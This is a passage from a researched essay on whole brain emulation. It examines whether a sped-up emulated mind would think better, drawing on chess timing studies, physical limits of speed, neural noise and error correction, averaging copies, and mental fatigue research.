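Other studies suggest that strong players do benefit from more time. *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts’ superior tactical decision-making* (Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues, 2012) compared the first move that players proposed with the move they finally chose, allowing up to five minutes for each position. Stronger players had better first moves, but in complex positions players at all levels tended to improve on their first idea. The quality of the first move accounted for 7.8 per cent of the variation in skill and the quality of the final move for 15.2 per cent, which suggests that stronger players made better use of the time.

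Chassy and colleagues point out two weaknesses. Both percentages are low, and an earlier study had found 29.2 per cent for the final move. Players also usually spend a couple of minutes orienting themselves before they suggest a move, so a "first" move is not an instant reaction. Even so, the finding that more time improves play seems fairly secure. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) cites five studies, including Moxley's, in which both experts and novices tended to play better with more time.

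The benefit of extra time probably depends on the kind of position. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) describes an experiment in which players gave a quick choice, then other candidate moves, then their best choice. Less skilled players had more trouble with short-term tactics than with long-term strategy, especially under time pressure. Tactics require a player to calculate specific sequences of moves, which extra time allows.

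Much of chess skill, however, shows before players have time to calculate. Chassy and colleagues showed 63 players, from candidate masters to some of the best in the world, 56 positions for five seconds each and asked which side stood better. Skill accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in their errors. At 1,000 times human speed, a weak player could take that five-second look in five milliseconds but would judge the position no better. Speed would help him more if he used it to practise. Ten years of practice would take under four days, if his opponents could keep up.

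Newer studies of tournament games seem at first to contradict this. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter analysed 80,359 moves from 1,592 games between players of roughly grandmaster strength, leaving out each player's first 15 moves because players memorise openings. They checked whether each move matched the choice of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. Each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a 2.3 percentage point lower chance of finding the best one. When they adjusted for the time left, the complexity of the position and the gap between the two best moves, the difference was still 1.6 points.

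The final version of the study, *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* by Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), reaches the same conclusion. It adds games with much shorter time limits, for a total of more than 215,000 moves. Infobae's *¿Pensar más tiempo garantiza mejores resultados?* (2026) reports that the pattern also held when the benchmark was Maia, a program that imitates human play.

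None of this means that thinking makes moves worse. Players decide when to stop, and they stop early when the answer is clear to them. In the accumulation model, strong evidence reaches the decision threshold quickly, and the resulting decision is usually right. Long thought is therefore partly a sign that the position is hard, sometimes in ways that a computer's measure of complexity misses.

In an interview, LMU Munich's *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (2026), Sunde distinguishes "spending time" from "having time". In the 2022 figures, among moves that took equally long, having ten more minutes left on the clock went with a 0.6 point higher chance of the best move. An emulation's speed-up increases the time it has. Sunde also says that extra minutes "simply cannot fix" the uncertainty behind a long think. His data do not establish this, because nobody could observe the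 same player deciding sooner in the same position.

Russek and colleagues found that online chess players thought longer in positions where calculation would help more, and that this relationship was stronger among better players. They studied more than 12 million games and estimated how much calculation would help in each position by comparing the move a program chose after a very shallow search with the one it chose after a deep search. A skilled player with extra subjective time would probably use much of it on positions where it would help.

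### From minutes to years

These studies cover seconds and minutes of thought, within games that last at most a few hours. At a speedup of 1,000, a deadline one week away leaves 19 subjective years. No experiment has given anyone 19 years to think about a problem without new information from outside. The square-root rule may overstate the gains long before then, because a person who is stuck may keep returning to the same mistaken idea. The chess results could also understate the gains, because someone with years to spare can learn a new field or check every line of a long proof, which no chess player can do in five minutes.

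The history of science offers some rough evidence about longer efforts. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one reader says he used four lists of significant advances to measure scientific output and found that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He had not put the work online, so it deserves little weight. He blamed organisation, since scientists cannot keep up with most of what others produce, but other readers thought the easy discoveries were gone. A graphene researcher said each experiment in his field had to be far more complicated than the one before.

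If poor organisation is to blame, a single mind doing the work of a thousand scientists would avoid much of the trouble, because it would not have a thousand colleagues to keep up with. If instead the remaining problems are harder, they are just as hard for a fast mind, and a second thousand years of thought would yield less than the first.

### A slow world

For an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human, a second lasts about 17 subjective minutes, so a colleague at human speed who answers an email in ten minutes seems to take a week. If an experiment needs a bacterial culture to grow for 12 hours, the emulation waits 500 subjective days. An operator could spare the emulation these waits by pausing it, but the experiment would not finish any sooner.

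Amdahl's formula for parallel computing also applies to whole projects. Suppose a research project takes five years at human speed, four for thinking and one for experiments. If the thinking runs 1,000 times faster, it takes a day and a half, but the project still takes just over a year. Faster thinking can't make the project more than five times as fast unless it also reduces the number of experiments. It might well do that, since a researcher with 1,000 subjective years to wait could plan the next experiment very carefully. Mathematics would gain much more, because it needs few new measurements.

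A faster mind gains only part of its speed advantage in programming, because it still has to wait for the computer. To a mind at 1,000 times human speed, a three-gigahertz processor would seem to run at three megahertz, about as fast as a home computer of the early 1980s. A program that took one minute to compile would seem to take almost 17 hours. Hanson still expects programmers and managers to be among the faster emulations, but he expects programmers to write mostly parallel software, because programs that must run step by step would seem too slow.

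Bodies cause a similar problem. If a full-sized robot arm takes half a second to reach for a cup, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed waits more than eight subjective minutes. Hanson argues that the height of the body an emulation can control naturally is inversely proportional to its speed, so this emulation's body would be about a millimetre tall. This is because a muscle's force grows with its cross-section, which is proportional to L² for a body of height L, while the mass it moves grows with L³. Acceleration is therefore proportional to 1/L, and the time a limb takes to swing through its own length is proportional to L, so a body a thousandth as tall can make the same movement in a thousandth of the time.

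Gravity would seem weak to an emulation in such a body, because a fall from the body's own height would last about 19 subjective seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for a person. Hanson adds that winds would seem stronger. The computer running the emulation would not fit inside the body and would have to control it from nearby. A simulated body avoids these difficulties if the work does not involve moving physical objects.

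Even in virtual reality, distance matters. Hanson's test for a natural meeting is that signal delays should be shorter than the participants' reaction times. If a human reaction takes 0.1 seconds, an emulation with a speed-up factor of k reacts in 0.1/k seconds of clock time. In that time a signal has to travel the distance D to the other person and back, so

D = c × 0.1 / (2k),

where c is again the speed of light. For k = 1,000 this gives 300 million × 0.0001 / 2 = 15,000 metres, or 15 km. In optical fibre, where signals are slower, the limit is about 10 km.

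| Speed-up factor | Subjective length of a one-second wait | Height of a body that moves naturally | Greatest distance for natural conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | 1.7 m | 15,000 km |
| 100 | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 cm | 150 km |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 1.7 mm | 15 km |
| 1,000,000 | 12 days | 0.0017 mm | 15 m |

These distances are for partners running at the same speed. Emulations running at 1,000 times human speed could meet colleagues across most of a city, but would wait at least 43 subjective minutes for a reply from the Moon. Hanson expects most emulations to crowd into a few large cities, partly for this reason, and to have very little interest in space travel.

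### The speed explosion

If fast minds can design faster computers, each gain in speed might bring the next one sooner. Chalmers traces this argument to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and quotes a version that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and the researchers themselves run on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years, by which time speed would be infinite.

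Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinite speed, but thinks the process might still approach the physical limits, which are probably far above human speed. Yudkowsky later marked his article obsolete and no longer endorses the argument from hardware trends.

Sotala mentions the time needed to build the computers as an obvious bottleneck. If 18 months of each two-year cycle are thinking and six are manufacturing, only the 18 months shrink as the researchers speed up. Ten doublings, enough for a thousandfold speed-up, would then take eight years instead of four, and every later doubling would still take about six months. Growth would still be very fast, but no longer explosive. The argument also assumes that each doubling needs the same amount of research. If each one needed twice as much as the last, the extra work would cancel the extra speed and every doubling would take two years.

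Hanson doubts that faster minds would add much to economic growth. He does expect an economy of emulations to double every few weeks, but mainly because factories could produce workers as quickly as they produce other equipment.

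## Neural noise and errors: what reliable hardware would correct

How much an emulated person would gain from reliable hardware depends on where their errors come from. Reliable hardware prevents only the errors that occur when the computer fails to run its program correctly. The simulated neurons can still vary at random, as living ones do, and the person can still misjudge a situation when the computer and the neurons are working normally.

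### Faults in the computer

A computer stores each number as a row of bits, and occasionally a bit flips, for instance when a charged particle strikes the chip. In an emulation, the harm would depend on which bit flipped. Flipping the last bit of a neuron's voltage would change it by far less than the neuron's own noise does, but flipping a leading bit of a synapse's strength could make that synapse thousands of times stronger, and it might stay that way.

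Computers guard against such faults by storing extra bits. The simplest method keeps three copies of every bit and takes a majority vote, so the result is wrong only if at least two copies fail. If each copy fails independently with a small probability p, this happens with probability about 3p². When p is one in a million, the vote fails about three times in a trillion. Server memory usually uses a method that needs less extra storage, adding 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which is enough to correct any single flipped bit and detect any two. An operator can catch faults in the processors by running the same step on two machines and comparing the results.

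If a check finds damage that the extra bits cannot repair, the operator can rerun the emulation from the last snapshot. Sandberg and Bostrom assign backups and error detection to a layer of software around the emulation, outside the simulated brain.

The second run can repeat the first exactly, down to every spike. This requires the snapshot, a record of each input and the simulated time it arrived, and the state of the program's random number generator. Such generators are pseudo-random, meaning they calculate each number from the previous ones, so the same starting value, or seed, always produces the same sequence.

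Rounding makes exact replay harder. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can change the last digit. If the processors add up a neuron's inputs in whatever order the messages arrive, two runs will soon differ slightly. In a chaotic brain, that difference could grow until the two runs produced different thoughts. For exact replay, the program therefore has to fix the order of the additions, which may slow it down.

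Exact replay repeats the person's mistakes. The operator can learn more by rerunning the same snapshot and input with a different random seed for the simulated noise. If an emulated accountant adds up a column wrongly but gets it right in 99 of 100 reruns, the mistake was bad luck. If she makes the same mistake in all 100, it comes from how she approaches the sum. Nobody can run this test on a living person, because their brain will have changed by the second attempt.

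### Where neural noise comes from

Much of the randomness in neurons comes from ion channels, the proteins that let charged atoms through a cell's membrane. Voltage changes the probability that a channel is open, but each channel opens and closes at random. The randomness averages out in large structures. The squid's giant nerve fibre, up to a millimetre wide, has so many channels that it behaves almost predictably.

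Most local connections in the human cortex run through fibres about 0.3 micrometres wide. Simulations suggest that in thinner fibres, a single sodium channel that opens by chance can set off a spike without any input. These spontaneous spikes become exponentially more common as the fibre narrows, and below about 0.1 micrometres they would make the fibre useless for communication. The thinnest fibres biologists have found in animals are about that wide.

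Channel noise also shifts the timing of real spikes. Only a few channels are open when a neuron reaches its firing threshold, so chance strongly affects exactly when it fires. In thin fibres, the timing error grows as the spike travels and can reach milliseconds, enough to affect timing-dependent learning at synapses. Channel noise causes less than 3 per cent of spikes to fail outright, even in very thin fibres.

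Synapses are much less dependable. When a spike arrives, many small synapses release either one packet of neurotransmitter or none, and the probability of release is typically low, so many spikes produce no signal in the receiving neuron. When a packet is released, its effect depends on how many molecules it contains (around 2,000), where it opens and how the receptors happen to respond. In many synapses, the standard deviation of the response to identical spikes is more than 20 per cent of the mean.

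### How the brain averages noise out

Brains cope with unreliable parts partly by using many neurons to carry the same signal. Suppose N neurons each carry it with random error of variance σ², and the errors of any two neurons have a correlation of ρ. The average of their signals then has an error variance of

σ² · [(1 − ρ)/N + ρ].

If the errors are independent, their correlation ρ is zero, and averaging 100 neurons reduces the variance to a hundredth of a single neuron's variance, σ². If ρ is 0.1, averaging 100 neurons reduces it only to 0.109σ², and averaging a million still leaves about 0.1σ², the same as ten independent neurons. Neurons share errors when they receive the same noisy input or when alertness rises and falls across the whole brain.

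Neurons' own random errors may matter less than single-cell recordings suggest. Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012), in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, simulated a network that located an object by combining sight and sound, with output neurons that fired at random. As they added output neurons, the network's precision approached the best that its input allowed. With many output neurons, removing the randomness would have made almost no difference to precision.

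Shared noise is a more promising target for correction, if it arises inside the brain. Reliable hardware would not remove noise already in the incoming data, and neither would more time to think.

### Random numbers in place of random molecules

A brain model contains none of this randomness unless someone adds it. The usual equations for ion channels calculate the average share of channels that are open, and the simplest spiking models have no channels. To make a faithful emulation, researchers would have to measure the brain's noise and reproduce it. For example, each time a spike reached a synapse, the program could draw a random number between 0 and 1 and transmit the spike only if the number was below that synapse's release probability.

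Reliable hardware would carry out this instruction perfectly, so the emulated person would be just as error-prone as the original.

Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, doubts that a computer could reproduce the brain's randomness well enough. He cites evidence that this randomness is 1/f noise, in which slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones. Following the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, he calls such randomness "wild", meaning that extreme events are far more common than a bell curve would predict and that each event affects later ones, unlike coin tosses. Shores also argues that noise helps brains learn by pushing their connections into new configurations. He thinks analogue noise does this better because it can take any value in a continuous range, whereas digital values have gaps between them.

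Sandberg and Bostrom argue that the gaps between digital values don't matter if they are smaller than the brain's own noise. That is easy to achieve, because sixteen bits divide a range of 100 millivolts into steps of about 1.5 microvolts, while recordings of the brain's electric field have a background noise of tens of microvolts. To reproduce the randomness, they suggest a pseudo-random generator that runs for a very long time before repeating, or a device that takes random numbers from quantum events. They think an emulation is very unlikely to need true randomness unless the apparent noise contains hidden information that the brain uses, and they know of no evidence for that.

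Wild randomness can be easy to imitate even when it is hard to predict. Dividing one bell-curve random number by another produces a distribution with infinite variance, and adding signals that fluctuate at different speeds produces noise with a long memory. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar patterns in human judgment. The errors in people's estimates include more extreme values than a bell curve would produce and stay correlated over long periods, and the paper reports that fairly simple algorithms can reproduce both features. It would be harder to measure the noise in a particular brain accurately enough to know what to imitate.

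Shores is right that an emulation would drift from the original person. He compares this to copying a slot machine, where the copy is also governed by chance and so will produce different results. He concludes that trying to emulate someone might create an entirely different person. But this drift is not a failure by Sandberg and Bostrom's looser standard. An emulation that met this standard would make errors as often as the original, even if on different occasions.

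### Turning the noise down

An emulation could be edited to remove neural noise. The simplest edit would replace each random process with its average. For example, a synapse might transmit 30 per cent of the time with a strength of 10, to a neuron that fires when it receives at least 5. The edited synapse would transmit every time with a strength of 3, which is too weak to make the neuron fire by itself.

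If ten such synapses receive a spike at once, the edited neuron gets an input of 30 and always fires, whereas the original stays silent about 3 per cent of the time. The edit makes the response to a strong signal more reliable. But if only one synapse receives a spike, the original neuron fires 30 per cent of the time and the edited one never does. Both versions receive the same average input, but in the edited one a weak signal never reaches the neuron's threshold.

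Noise can help a brain detect faint signals, an effect known as stochastic resonance. The noise must be strong enough to lift the signal over the detection threshold, but not so strong that it drowns the signal out. Experiments have found the effect in the touch receptors of crayfish, in paddlefish that sense electric fields, and in human balance. Sandberg and Bostrom note, however, that it occurs in systems that were not making the best use of their information to begin with. Someone editing an emulation might get the same benefit, or a larger one, by lowering the threshold.

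The effect of noise also depends on where it enters. In *Bodily motion fluctuation improves reaching success rate in a neurophysical agent*, noise in the neurons controlling a simulated agent's movements made those movements more accurate. Random forces on the agent's body made its movements less accurate but sometimes helped it reach its goal.

Learning by trial and error needs some variation, because someone who always repeats the same action cannot discover a better one. Sanborn and colleagues describe experiments in which people chose between options whose rewards kept changing. The model that best matched the participants' choices added noise to their updates of each option's value. Follow-up work found that this noise was useful when the rewards were volatile.

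In the same paper, Sanborn and colleagues propose a larger role for noise. What a person sees or hears usually has far too many possible explanations for the brain to check them all. They suggest that the brain instead moves at random from one hypothesis to a similar one, spending more time on the more probable ones, and bases its judgment on this sample. Without randomness, the search could get stuck on the first plausible idea. If this theory is correct, reducing noise everywhere might make an emulated person more consistent but less intelligent. Running the emulation faster would be safer, since it could then consider more hypotheses before a deadline. The extra hypotheses would help less than the same number of independent ones, because each resembles the last.

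In other studies, noise was only harmful. *Emergent structured transition from variation to repetition in a biologically-plausible model* describes a simulated brain circuit that learned to repeat a rewarded movement. Without added noise, 82 per cent of its final movements went to the target. The share fell to 64, 53 and 20 per cent as the noise rose to 10, 30 and 50 per cent of each neuron's activity. This model had a separate component for exploring, so it did not need noisy neurons to try new movements. *Increasing Motor Noise Impairs Reinforcement Learning in Healthy Individuals* reports a similar effect in people, who learned less well from rewards when the experimenters added noise that worked much like false feedback about their movements.

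Some of the brain's noise probably exists because precision takes more space and energy. Thin fibres are noisy, but they need less of both. A fly uses about 10 per cent of its resting energy on its light-sensing cells, where accuracy is especially valuable. An emulation would not have this reason to tolerate noise, because a reliable simulated fibre takes up no more room than a noisy one, and drawing random numbers to simulate noise adds to the computer's work.

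The evidence favours reducing noise selectively. Thin fibres and unreliable synapses seem like good candidates for correction where tolerating noise only saves energy, but circuits used for exploration or sampling should probably stay noisy. Researchers could start many runs from one snapshot, vary the amount of noise in one region, and see which run performed best. They would need to test flexibility as well as accuracy on routine tasks, since those tasks might not reveal a loss of flexibility.

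Removing all random numbers from the emulation would still not make its neurons fire regularly. Networks in which excitation and inhibition nearly balance can be chaotic, and their neurons then fire almost as irregularly as if they were random. Two runs from exactly the same state would be identical, but in ordinary life the emulation would never be in exactly the same state twice, so it might still answer the same question differently on different days.

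### How many mistakes come from noise

Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, used a card game to find out where people lose accuracy. Participants saw between 2 and 16 cards, each showing a tilted pattern, at about three a second, and had to decide which of two or three decks the cards came from. Each deck favoured a different tilt, but the decks overlapped so much that a single card was weak evidence, so the best strategy was to add up the evidence from all the cards. People did noticeably worse than a program that followed this strategy perfectly.

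Participants might have misperceived the cards, combined the evidence badly or slipped when choosing an answer. Slips in choosing would add the same amount of error however many cards there were, but the unexplained variability in people's choices grew with the number of cards. Poor eyesight could produce that growth, but only if people's tilt thresholds were about 19 degrees in the two-deck game and 23 degrees in the three-deck game. In a second experiment, the researchers measured the threshold directly at about 2.4 degrees. Most of the loss therefore happened while people were interpreting the cards and combining the evidence.

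This loss could still have come from a faulty rule, such as giving too much weight to the latest card. According to Sanborn and colleagues, the experimenters tested this by showing people the same sequences more than once. A faulty rule gives the same answer to the same cards each time, while random error makes the answers vary. About two-thirds of the loss was random. This random error removed around 30 per cent of the information in each card, roughly as if people had seen only seven of every ten cards.

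Even perfect reasoning would leave many errors, because the evidence itself is ambiguous. Drevet, Drugowitsch and Wyart (2022), in *Efficient stabilization of imprecise statistical inference through conditional belief updating*, used a related task in which people sorted a series of observations into categories. Participants were right 76.9 per cent of the time, compared with 87.0 per cent for the best possible reasoning from the same imperfect view of the evidence. Perfect reasoning would have prevented about 10 of the roughly 23 errors in every 100 answers.

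People are also inconsistent when the options are easy to see. In studies that Sanborn and colleagues review, people offered the same pair of gambles a second time changed their choice about 25 per cent of the time if the two were worth about the same. In an analysis that allowed for a gradual drift towards safer choices, more than 14 per cent of repeated answers were still inconsistent. In two studies, people were inconsistent only 2 to 5 per cent of the time when one gamble was clearly better. Reducing neural noise might therefore make the most difference to close decisions, where a mistake often matters least.

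Beck and colleagues argue that neuroscientists blame too much on noise. In their example, a politician hires two polling companies, one of which surveys 900 people a week and the other 100. If true approval is 60 per cent, weighting the results by sample size gives an estimate with a typical error of about 1.5 percentage points, while simply averaging the two polls gives a typical error of about 2.6 points. The simple average varies more from week to week even though the calculation adds no noise. An observer who did not know the method might well attribute the extra variation to noise in the politician's brain.

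The same thing happened in their simulated network for sight and sound when its connections gave too much weight to the less reliable sense. Its estimates stayed well short of the best possible precision, however many neurons it had. Beck and colleagues expect such errors to dominate in complex tasks. Nobody knows every way a car can look, and even with perfect knowledge an exact calculation could take far too long, so brains have to approximate. They describe a program for reading handwritten digits that has no internal noise but mistakes a rotated 2 for a 3 every time.

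In another of their examples, poor computation amplifies existing noise. Two simulated detectors judged the tilt of a striped pattern with a little random noise in the image. The answers of the detector tuned to the wrong stripe width varied 54 times as much as those of the well-tuned one. Removing the noise would have made both perfectly consistent. An operator could fix the problem by correcting the detector wherever the noise came from, but could remove the noise itself only if it came from the eye's own cells.

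These arguments are compatible with the results of the card game, where people knew the rules and only had to add up evidence. Object recognition and most real problems are harder to approximate well, so a larger share of the errors is likely to repeat. *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* also suggests a test, which is to compare how well people's eyes track two moving targets that carry equal information. If noise is the limit, both targets should be equally easy to follow, but if poor computation is the limit, people should do better with the target that suits their motion-sensitive neurons.

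In the card game, "random" means only that people gave different answers to the same cards. The variation might have come from noise in ion channels and synapses, from a search through hypotheses, or from small differences in the brain's state at the start of each trial, including lapses caused by tiredness or wandering attention. Reducing synaptic noise would remove only the variation it causes, so this edit could recover at most two-thirds of the accuracy people lose through imperfect reasoning in the game.

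Bias and noise can also be linked. In *Late Bayesian inference in mental transformations*, Remington, Parks and Jazayeri (2018) found that people's answers were more biased towards their prior expectations when a task required more complex mental steps. They interpret this as compensation for the noise those steps add. *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference* (2021) offers a related theory that both bias and variability arise because exact calculation takes a lot of mental effort.

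This kind of compensation would complicate the edit. Suppose the quantities a person has to estimate vary around a known average with a variance of 1, and perception adds noise with a variance of 1. The best policy is to move every estimate halfway towards the average, which gives a mean squared error of 0.5. If an operator removes the noise, the person will still move every estimate halfway at first, and the error will fall only to 0.25. To reach zero, the person has to learn to trust the clearer perceptions, so an edited emulation might need practice before it got the full benefit.

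### Averaging the answers of copies

Running several copies of an emulation would reduce random error without changing anything in the brain. Suppose each copy has to estimate a number. Its error is b + e, where the bias b is the same for every copy and the random part e differs, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². When n copies work independently and the operator averages their answers, the bias stays the same and the variance of the random part falls to σ²/n. The mean squared error is therefore

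b² + σ²/n.

If b² and σ² both equal 1, the error is 2.0 with one copy, 1.5 with two and 1.1 with ten, and no number of copies can bring it below 1. The second copy provides half of the possible improvement. Going from ten copies to 100 takes ten times as much computation and reduces the error by only 0.09.

The copies must use different random numbers. If they start from the same snapshot with the same seed and input, they will all give the same answer. Even with different seeds, they will share any temporary state the person was in at the time of the snapshot. If the person felt unusually gloomy that morning, all hundred copies would tend to make gloomy forecasts. This error varies from day to day in a living person, but among copies of one snapshot it acts as a bias. If half of σ² came from such shared moods, the error in the example could never fall below 1.5. Using snapshots from different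 days would reduce this bias.

The nearest test with living people is to ask one person the same question twice. Vul and Pashler (2008) did this with numerical questions in *Measuring the Crowd Within*. Steegen (2014), introducing a replication of the study, says the average of a person's guesses was more accurate than a single guess, and describes this as a "wisdom of crowds" effect within one individual. But averaging one person's guesses helped much less than averaging the guesses of two different people, according to a blog summary also called *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2014).

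This comparison probably understates what copies could do, because people who answer twice may remember their first guess and stay close to it, while copies need not know one another's answers. Even so, the result suggests that much of a person's error on such questions is the same each time, and copies would repeat it.

Different people have partly different biases, so emulations of different people would make a better panel. In the table, one person's error is again 2.0, half of the squared bias is common to everyone, and the other half varies independently from person to person.

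| Answers averaged | Copies of one person | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.52 |
| No limit | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The copies could vote on questions with two possible answers. If each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority of 11 copies is right about 75 per cent of the time. If the person tends to misunderstand the question and each copy has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority is right about 25 per cent of the time. Like extra thinking time, voting makes a systematic mistake more likely, and the wrong answer may also look more convincing because most of the copies agree on it.

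## Mental fatigue: whether an emulated brain would still tire

Mental fatigue is a fall in performance, or in willingness to exert effort, after prolonged mental work. Scientists have studied it for more than a century without arriving at a mature theory, according to RISC's seminar announcement *Origins and consequences of cognitive fatigue* (2025). Waste products may build up in the brain, or some fuel may run short. The feeling may also be the brain's estimate that another activity would be more worthwhile. An operator could remove fatigue from an emulation in any of these cases, but doing so would be much riskier if fatigue is such an estimate.

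### What a day of mental work does

People can keep up their performance on a tiring task for hours. In *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions*, Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022) had 40 people work for six and a quarter hours on two tasks in which a new letter appeared every 1.6 seconds. In one task, the letter's colour told participants whether to classify it as a vowel or consonant, or as upper or lower case. In the other, called N-back, they said whether the letter matched the one shown N letters earlier. For 24 participants, the colour changed 12 times in every 24 letters and N was 3. The other 16 had an easy version, with one colour change and an N of 1.

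Both groups answered more than 80 per cent of the trials correctly all day. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point in each of the five sessions, and no faster in the group with the hard tasks. Tiredness ratings rose by about nine points per session on a 100-point scale, again with no clear difference between the groups.

Between blocks of letters, participants chose between a small payment that required little or no waiting or effort and 50 euros with a condition attached, such as a longer wait, another half hour of the letter task or half an hour of cycling. The experimenters set the small payments so that each person started the day choosing the easy option about half the time. As the day went on, the hard-task group chose it more and more often, while the easy-task group's choices did not change. Both groups also chose between a smaller payment and a lottery, neither of which required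 patience or effort, and those choices did not shift in either group.

Performance on a practised task is a poor test of whether an emulation tires. An emulated manager could pass such a test at the end of a long day and still be avoiding every option that requires effort.

Shorter periods of work also have effects, though the experiments do not entirely agree on what they are. In *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies*, Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih (2015) compared 60 to 90 minutes of taxing mental work with the same time spent watching relaxing videos, and report that the work made people's economic preferences less stable. Wiehler and colleagues instead found a steady shift towards easy options, with no loss of consistency.

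Harder tasks make people feel moderately more tired. In *Differentiating linked cognitive states under task demand and sleep restriction*, participants felt half a standard deviation more tired in the hard version of N-back than in the easy one (d = 0.5). The difference was similar for a test of sustained attention (d = 0.45) and larger for a battery of several tasks done at once (r = 0.56, a different measure of effect size). These figures don't measure how much worse people performed.

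Averages also hide large differences between people. Holgado, Sanabria and Place (2026), in *Do All Paths Lead to Mental Fatigue or Is It Merely a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy?*, describe experiments in which participants kept doing a demanding task until their performance fell below a threshold they did not know about. The first reached that point after 9 minutes and the last after 120. When participants traced how they had felt during the task, boredom was more prominent than any other feeling, including fatigue.

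Holgado and colleagues argue that much of what researchers call mental fatigue could be boredom, sleepiness or low motivation, because most studies ask participants only about fatigue. Practice can also hide fatigue by making the task easier. But boredom alone cannot explain the changed choices in the daylong experiment unless the harder tasks were also more boring.

### By-products that build up in the brain

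Wiehler and colleagues suspect that glutamate, the chemical most excitatory neurons use to signal, causes mental fatigue. Neighbouring cells normally clear it away. If hard thinking releases it faster than they can clear it, glutamate collects in the fluid between cells, where it disrupts signalling and at high levels kills neurons. The researchers propose that the brain prevents this by making it harder to activate the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that people need to override habits or impulses. A person can still activate it if enough is at stake. This would explain why participants stayed accurate, which earned them money, while they grew less willing to wait or make an effort.

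Their model of the build-up amounts to a simple equation. If X is the amount of the substance and u is how hard the region is working, then

dX/dt = a·u − c·X,

where a is the rate of build-up and c the rate of clearance. Under constant work X rises quickly at first and then levels off at a·u/c. If clearance removed half the substance every two hours (an invented figure), X would cover 88 per cent of the distance to its plateau in six hours of work.

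The evidence comes from magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which uses a scanner to estimate the concentration of chemicals in tissue. At the end of the day, glutamate in the lateral prefrontal cortex was about 10 per cent higher in the hard-task group than in the easy-task group, but there was no difference in the visual cortex. Glutamate and glutamine, a related chemical measured with it, also diffused more freely in the prefrontal cortex of the hard-task group. This would fit the chemicals having moved into the fluid between cells, where molecules travel more easily. Participants with a larger increase in diffusion tended to shift further towards easy options (r = 0.43). The correlation with glutamate concentration was weaker (r = 0.30) and could easily have been due to chance.

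However, glutamate concentration had not clearly risen in the hard-task group. The gap between the groups opened mainly because the level fell in the easy-task group. Wiehler and colleagues suggest that everyone started the day with a high level because the scanner and the instructions were new. The physicist Harald Möller objects in *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance* (2022) that nobody measured glutamate before the work began. The fall could mean that the easy task became automatic and needed less brain activity.

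Möller also shows that a build-up of glutamate between cells is an implausible explanation for the measured rise. A 10 per cent rise is about 1 millimole per litre of tissue. The fluid between cells makes up a fifth of the tissue, so if all the extra glutamate were there, its concentration in the fluid would be about 5 millimoles per litre. The normal level is 0.003, and a few hundredths of a millimole per litre kill neurons within minutes. Even if every synapse released glutamate at the same moment, the scanner's reading would rise by only about 0.15 per cent. The extra signal almost certainly came from inside cells, and it may reflect how they were producing energy. A smaller build-up between cells remains possible, but this method could not have detected it.

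Newer work has not strengthened the case for the glutamate explanation. *Neurometabolic predictors of mental effort in the frontal cortex*, from 2025, reports that people with middling glutamate levels in a different frontal region exerted the most mental effort, an inverted-U relationship. That result compares different people, not the same person at different hours, but it makes a simple rule that more glutamate means more fatigue less likely. In *Characterization of glutamatergic changes associated with mental fatigue*, Read, Lamalle and colleagues (2025) plan to track glutamate and glutamine in 50 adults during work and rest with a much stronger scanner. Their poster contains hypotheses but no results. *Operational drift*, a 2026 article on research into the restorative effects of nature, nevertheless treats glutamate accumulation as an established basis of fatigue.

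Monai (2026) proposes a different chemical cause in *Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery*. Active neurons change the levels of potassium, calcium, magnesium and acidity in the fluid around them, and those levels affect how readily neurons fire. Applying the mixture of ions found during waking to part of a sleeping mouse's cortex makes the activity there look more like waking activity. Monai suggests that long mental work makes it harder for the brain to maintain the right mixture and reset it afterwards. He found no study that directly tested this during ordinary mental work.

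A model below level 6 would leave out the levels of all metabolites, including glutamate, so it would not tire because of glutamate. The cause Monai describes might be missing even from a model with every ion channel, because the usual equations hold ion concentrations outside the cell constant.

If a model is detailed enough to tire and a build-up of glutamate causes the fatigue, the operator could keep glutamate at its rested level by resetting it after every step. The reset would have to remove only the excess, since removing all the glutamate would also stop the neurons from signalling. It might be easier to edit the circuit that responds to the build-up, but Wiehler and colleagues say it is unclear how the brain would monitor glutamate, if it does so at all.

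An emulation could help to settle whether brain chemistry causes mental fatigue. Wiehler and colleagues acknowledge that their results are only correlations and that proving a cause would require manipulating the chemistry. An operator could start two runs from one snapshot, give both the same day's work and hold the suspected substance constant in one. If both runs shifted towards easy options, the substance would be a by-product of fatigue rather than its cause. This test would be convincing only if the model's chemistry had already proved accurate in other ways.

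### A resource that runs out

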